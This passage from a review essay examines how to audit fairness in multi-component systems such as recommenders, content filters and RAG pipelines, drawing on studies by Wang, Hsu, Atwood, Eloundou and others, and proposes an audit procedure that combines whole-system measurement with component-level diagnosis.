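Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) had tested this penalty on single models in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*. In one task, the model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without a penalty, it was 84.5% accurate, and the share of low earners it misclassified as high earners differed by 0.12 between men and women. The MMD penalty reduced this difference to below 0.01 while accuracy stayed above 83%. The older penalty used by Beutel and colleagues, which acts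 only on correlation, never reduced it below 0.02. Prost and colleagues suspect this is because the older penalty matches only the averages and variances of the scores.

"Practical Compositional Fairness" also applies both penalties to the click model of a production recommender. The correlation penalty reduced the total gap in pairwise accuracy by 60%, and the MMD penalty cut the remaining gap by 65%, leaving about a seventh of the original gap. Overall performance stayed about the same in live experiments.

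When Wang and colleagues retrained one component with the MMD penalty, the end-to-end gap was between 0.067 and 0.088, depending on the component, compared with 0.013 when they retrained all three. This is the best evidence in the paper that separate teams could achieve in practice what the offline test predicts. However, the results table has no row for the system without the penalty, and according to a footnote the figures aren't directly comparable with those of the offline test, so readers can't work out from the table how much of the gap the retraining removed.

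The table also leaves out the quality of the rankings and any effect on users. A model can most easily satisfy a penalty on differences between groups by giving every item nearly the same score, so a small gap may have come with a large loss of accuracy. The live experiments by Prost and colleagues are reassuring about one penalised model, but they don't show what happens when a system multiplies the scores of three such models.

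### A perfect component that widened the gap

The 2019 version contains one more test on the production system, which Wang and colleagues left out in 2021. They replaced the click component with an artificial one that always scored the clicked item 0.51 and the unclicked item 0.49. This component ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is perfect for both groups and its gap is zero. Yet the overall system's gap rose from 0.155 to 0.172, and its accuracy fell from 0.586 to 0.505 for group A and from 0.741 to 0.677 for group B.

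A score of 0.51 is only about 4% higher than one of 0.49, so the clicked item loses whenever the two satisfaction components together score the other item more than about 4% higher. The artificial component had almost no influence on the product, and the result is close to what the system would do with no click component. When Wang and colleagues used scores of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the satisfaction components together had to score the other item more than nine times as high to outweigh the click component, and the gap fell to 0.019.

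The test is a counterexample on a production system's own data, though it doesn't predict what a team's fix would do, because no real click model predicts clicks perfectly. The counterexample is possible because both fairness measures depend only on the order of a component's scores, while the composite score, which is the product of the components' scores, also depends on their size. If a team squared all of its component's positive scores, the component would rank every item exactly as before and get the same result on both measures, but it would count twice as much in the logarithm of the composite score.

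## The case for auditing the whole system

Wang and colleagues' counterfactual test is for a company that has found a gap and wants to know which model to fix. They propose no procedure for auditors, who have to judge a system, so the implications for auditors are inferences from their paper and later work.

### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

An auditor who tests only the components can pass an unfair system. The bookshop would pass under two-level exposure, although its customers see both white authors first. This error would have been small on the production recommender, where the gap was only 0.022.

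The auditor can also fail a fair system whose biases cancel out, as when one component doubles the scores of group A's items and the other halves them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.25 |
| Second component | 0.1, 0.125 | 0.2, 0.25 |
| Product | 0.04, 0.0625 | 0.04, 0.0625 |
| Product after a fix to the first component | 0.02, 0.031 | 0.04, 0.0625 |

The first component ranks both of A's items on top and the second ranks both of B's on top, so each has an exposure gap of 1. The product treats the groups identically, so the gap of the whole system is 0. If the auditor makes the first team match A's scores to B's, both of B's items move above both of A's, and the system's gap rises to 1.

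Dwork and Ilvento concluded that an auditor cannot safely call a system fair or unfair from component tests alone. They add that the auditor must first decide which outcome matters. For a college applicant, that may be getting at least one offer, while for the bookshop's authors it is presumably their place in the list that customers see.

### Fair models and users who want different things

So far the question has been whether a system is fair to the people whose items it ranks. Hsu and colleagues study fairness to viewers, the users who receive the recommendations. Their main example is a job site whose models predict views, clicks and applications. The site multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results and shows the job with the highest total. A user's *utility* is the same kind of sum, but it uses actual outcomes instead of predictions, and its weights reflect how much the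 user's group values each outcome.

Suppose the site can show one of two jobs, and its predictions are exactly right for everyone. The majority of users care mostly about jobs worth clicking on, with a weight of 0.8 for a click and 0.2 for an application. The minority care mostly about jobs worth applying for, so their weights are reversed.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.9 | 0.5 |
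| Chance of an application | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Utility for the majority | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Utility for the minority | 0.26 | 0.42 |

If the site uses the majority's weights, everyone sees Job 1, which is worth almost three times as much to the majority as to the minority. If it uses the minority's weights, everyone sees Job 2, and the gap between the groups nearly closes, but the majority loses a good deal. An auditor who tested the two models separately would find nothing wrong with either. The site could give each group its own weights, but Hsu and colleagues assume it doesn't, because treating users differently by demographic group raises legal concerns.

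They divide the total gap in utility into three parts. The first arises because the system works better for users with features that are common only in the advantaged group, such as experience in a male-dominated industry like construction. The second arises because it works worse for users with features that are common only in the disadvantaged group. The third remains even between users with identical features, and their first theorem puts an upper limit on it. This limit grows with the models' errors multiplied by the difference between the groups' preferences. It also grows with the distance between the system's weights and each group's own. Better models reduce the errors, but a single set of weights can't match both groups when their preferences differ.

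An upper limit cannot prove that there is a gap, since the limit can be high while the gap is zero. The case for a gap therefore rests on examples like the job site. The measure also depends on how one compares utility between groups. If one group's weights were exactly double the other's, both groups would rank every job the same way and both would get their favourite, yet the formula would report a gap. (In the example, each group's weights add up to 1 to avoid this.)

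### What retrieval leaves out

Hsu and colleagues' second theorem concerns retrieval, whose quality they measure by the best item it finds for a user, counting every outcome equally. Suppose the models and weights are perfect, but retrieval quality is more than ε higher for the advantaged group than for users of the kind found in both groups. According to the theorem, the advantaged group's utility is then higher by at least ε times the smallest preference weight.

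The proof doesn't establish this. It derives an upper bound on utility for each group of users and subtracts one bound from the other, as if both groups had reached theirs. A small example shows that the theorem can fail. Suppose users value an application at 1 and a click at 0.1, and retrieval finds one job for each user. Advantaged users always click and never apply, which gives a retrieval quality of 1 and a utility of 0.1. The comparison users both click and apply 40% of the time and otherwise do neither, which gives a quality of 0.8 and a utility of 0.44. By this measure, retrieval is better for the advantaged users, but their utility is much lower. The theorem would hold if users valued all outcomes equally and the system always showed the best item retrieved.

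Regardless of the theorem, if retrieval drops a good job, neither a component test nor the counterfactual test will reveal the loss, because both start from the candidates that remain.

### A search for better weights

Hsu and colleagues also propose a remedy that treats the system as a closed box. *Bayesian optimisation* tries some weights, observes the result, fits a statistical model of how results depend on weights, and uses the model to choose what to try next. Companies already use it to raise a single target. The new version pursues both average utility and equality between groups. For two groups, the equality score is

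1 − 4(s − ½)²

where s is one group's share when the two groups' average utilities are added together. The score is 1 for equal utilities and 0 if one group gets everything. On the job site it is 0.77 for Job 1 and 0.996 for Job 2. If the majority makes up 80% of users, average utility is 0.64 for Job 1 and 0.47 for Job 2, so a company that looked only at the average would choose Job 1.

"Practical Compositional Fairness" reports tests of its method on film ratings, two sets of shopping data and one synthetic dataset. In each, 80% of users belonged to one group, and the models were about equally accurate for both groups. On all four datasets, the method achieved significantly better equality than either random search or a search for average utility alone. On the electronics shopping data, its average utility was slightly below that of random search.

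These experiments are weak evidence of how large such gaps are in real systems, because Hsu and colleagues simulated the differences in preference. In both shopping datasets the two outcomes tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers reversed one to create a conflict. They also shuffled the users' genders in the film data. The results show that the search can narrow a gap where one exists. The framework covers only one recommended item and treats each visit as independent, which the researchers call a major limitation, since one bad experience can drive a user away for good.

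They misdescribe the earlier work when they write that Wang and colleagues multiply the outcomes themselves, so that an item counts as good only if it is good in every respect. Wang and colleagues multiply predicted scores, and neither of their measures uses more than one recorded outcome. A better criticism is that one outcome may be too few, since an audit based only on clicks could miss a gap in satisfaction.

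### From a gap to a repair

Once an auditor has found a gap in the whole system, the company can try to close it by changing the models' weights, which requires no retraining. But this can only reduce a biased model's influence, along with any useful information it provides. To repair the models, the company still needs the counterfactual test to find out which team should act.

This matters because the people who make the repairs have little time for them. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 interviews with 11 practitioners who build recommenders at seven large technology companies. All of them spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and their companies' fairness teams usually joined only once a model was in online testing. One participant said their team would normally just comply with a request to remove a single feature, but anything bigger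 would need a broader discussion. They described some feedback as "something I agree with, but I cannot solve." An audit that reports only an overall gap seems likely to get that response. The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common these attitudes are.

The counterfactual test runs on past data, so it can't show how users would respond to the corrected ranking. This is a reason for caution, because the interview participants found it hard to predict how users would behave and often discovered new biases after launch.

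*Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which Beutel co-authored, studies filters that remove a comment if any one of several classifiers flags it. The researchers corrected the individual classifiers, but their goal was for the whole filter to flag acceptable comments equally often for each group. Equal error rates across groups in each classifier don't guarantee this. Suppose two classifiers both flag 10% of each group's acceptable comments. If they flag the same comments from group A but different ones from group B, the filter removes 10% of A's acceptable comments and 20% of B's.

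Atwood and colleagues trained every classifier with the MMD penalty, but changed which examples it applies to. The usual method compares the groups on comments that don't break the classifier's own rule. Theirs uses only comments that break no rule, which are the ones the filter should not flag. They proved that equal error rates on these comments make the whole filter fair if no two classifiers flag the same comment. As they acknowledge, that is a strong assumption, since a comment can easily be both toxic and insulting. The change also saves computation, because all the classifiers can share one set of examples. To save more, they applied the penalty for only one randomly chosen group at each training step.

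On a public dataset of online comments, "Practical Compositional Fairness" compared penalties on three separate classifiers with a penalty on a single classifier trained to predict the filter's overall decision. In tests on all four groups, the separate classifiers were more accurate at the same level of fairness in the whole filter. The models were very small, so the result may not hold for larger ones. In a real content filter, the new method reduced the ratio of a minority group's false-alarm rate to that of the baseline population by 35% for one group and 17% for another, while the accuracy measure fell by about 4%. The original ratios are not public, so it is unclear how much unfairness remained.

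*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also combines a repair to one component with a test of the final output. The system answers questions for which a man and a woman are both correct answers, and it is unfair if it names only one of them and favours one gender. The search component was better at finding the woman's article on eight of nine topics, yet the system favoured the man on four, so an audit of search alone would have misjudged several topics. The researchers used the system's final answers to decide how to retrain the reranker for each topic, which reduced the average disparity by 51% on one dataset and 40% on another.

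In the same paper, the system favoured men on some of five topics and women on others, by an average of 1.75 percentage points. When the researchers let these opposite biases cancel, the average was only 0.04 points. An audit that reports a single figure for the whole system can therefore miss unfairness, just as a product can hide opposite biases in its components.

### Testing what a chatbot tells its users

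Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of what an auditor can learn from outputs alone. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, they examined whether OpenAI's models answer people differently depending on their names. They took 1.1 million distinct opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies with different user names. A language model then judged whether the differences fitted a harmful stereotype. The study covers complete replies to real requests, but not the replies users originally received.

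Replies can differ by chance, so the researchers took the rate of differences that fit the stereotype and subtracted the rate of those that went against it. Of the six models, the newer ones had a net rate for gender below 0.1% across random conversations. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, which is another reason to report results separately for each task. The judge's ratings correlated well with human ratings for gender (0.86) but poorly for comparisons between Hispanic and white names (0.34), so the results on race are less reliable.

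The researchers supplied the name through either ChatGPT's stored memories or a profile that users write themselves. With the same model, GPT-4o mini, the rates were about twice as high for stored memories as for profiles. An auditor who tested the model with only one of these features would have misjudged the other. Output tests can also help locate a cause if the auditor can run them at different stages of development. Across four models and several tasks, Eloundou and colleagues found biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, than before it.

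### An audit that uses both

These results suggest using the whole system for the verdict and the components for the diagnosis. For a recommender, an audit could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the outcome, the groups, the measure and the largest acceptable gap before looking at any results. Include combinations of groups where the data allow it. Dwork and Ilvento point out that an employer can achieve parity by race and by gender and still treat parents of a particular race and gender unfairly.
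2. Measure the gap and its direction in the list that users actually see. Do this for several list lengths, and separately for each topic or market.
3. Compare each group's share of the catalogue, the retrieved candidates, the top of the scored list and the final list, to find the stage at which the gap appears.
4. Run the counterfactual test on each component, and on combinations of components. Three components have seven possible combinations and ten have 1,023, which is manageable for an offline calculation.
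5. After the teams have changed their models, measure the final list again with real users. Repeat the audit when models or weights change.

Step 4 is worth doing even if step 2 shows no gap. In the example with opposite biases, the system is fair only as long as neither team improves its model, and both teams would learn from the test that they need to make their changes together.

The steps require different kinds of access. To measure exposure, an auditor needs the displayed lists and the group of each item. The pairwise measure also requires clicks, preferably on pairs that the system showed in random order. The counterfactual test requires the component scores of every candidate, but not the models, their code or their training data. To test one component, the auditor needs only that component's scores and the composite scores, so the other teams don't have to reveal anything. The auditor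 can calculate each new composite score by dividing the old one by the component's old score and multiplying by the corrected score, provided no old component score is zero.

Outsiders often see only the system's outputs. They can collect recommendation lists and estimate each group's exposure if they can work out which group each item belongs to, but they can't tell whether a gap comes from retrieval or from a particular model. Companies can make outside tests easier without disclosing everything. Eloundou and colleagues couldn't release their private conversations, but they published instructions for simulating ChatGPT with any user profile, so others can run similar tests on public prompts.

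The law may also affect who can audit a system. Yan and colleagues describe the European Union's Digital Services Act as authorising yearly assessments of online platforms that cover fairness, illegal content and human rights. Assessing a platform sounds closer to auditing a whole system than to testing one model, but this description doesn't specify which measure of fairness an auditor should use or at what stage. Hsu and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act also supports looking beyond single models, because it regulates AI "systems". That word helps determine which products the law covers, but it doesn't by itself establish what an auditor should measure. Where no law requires a test, a company may prefer not to run one. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations avoided assessing fairness for fear that the findings would increase their legal liability, although the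 practitioners interviewed for their own study mostly found their legal teams clear and helpful.
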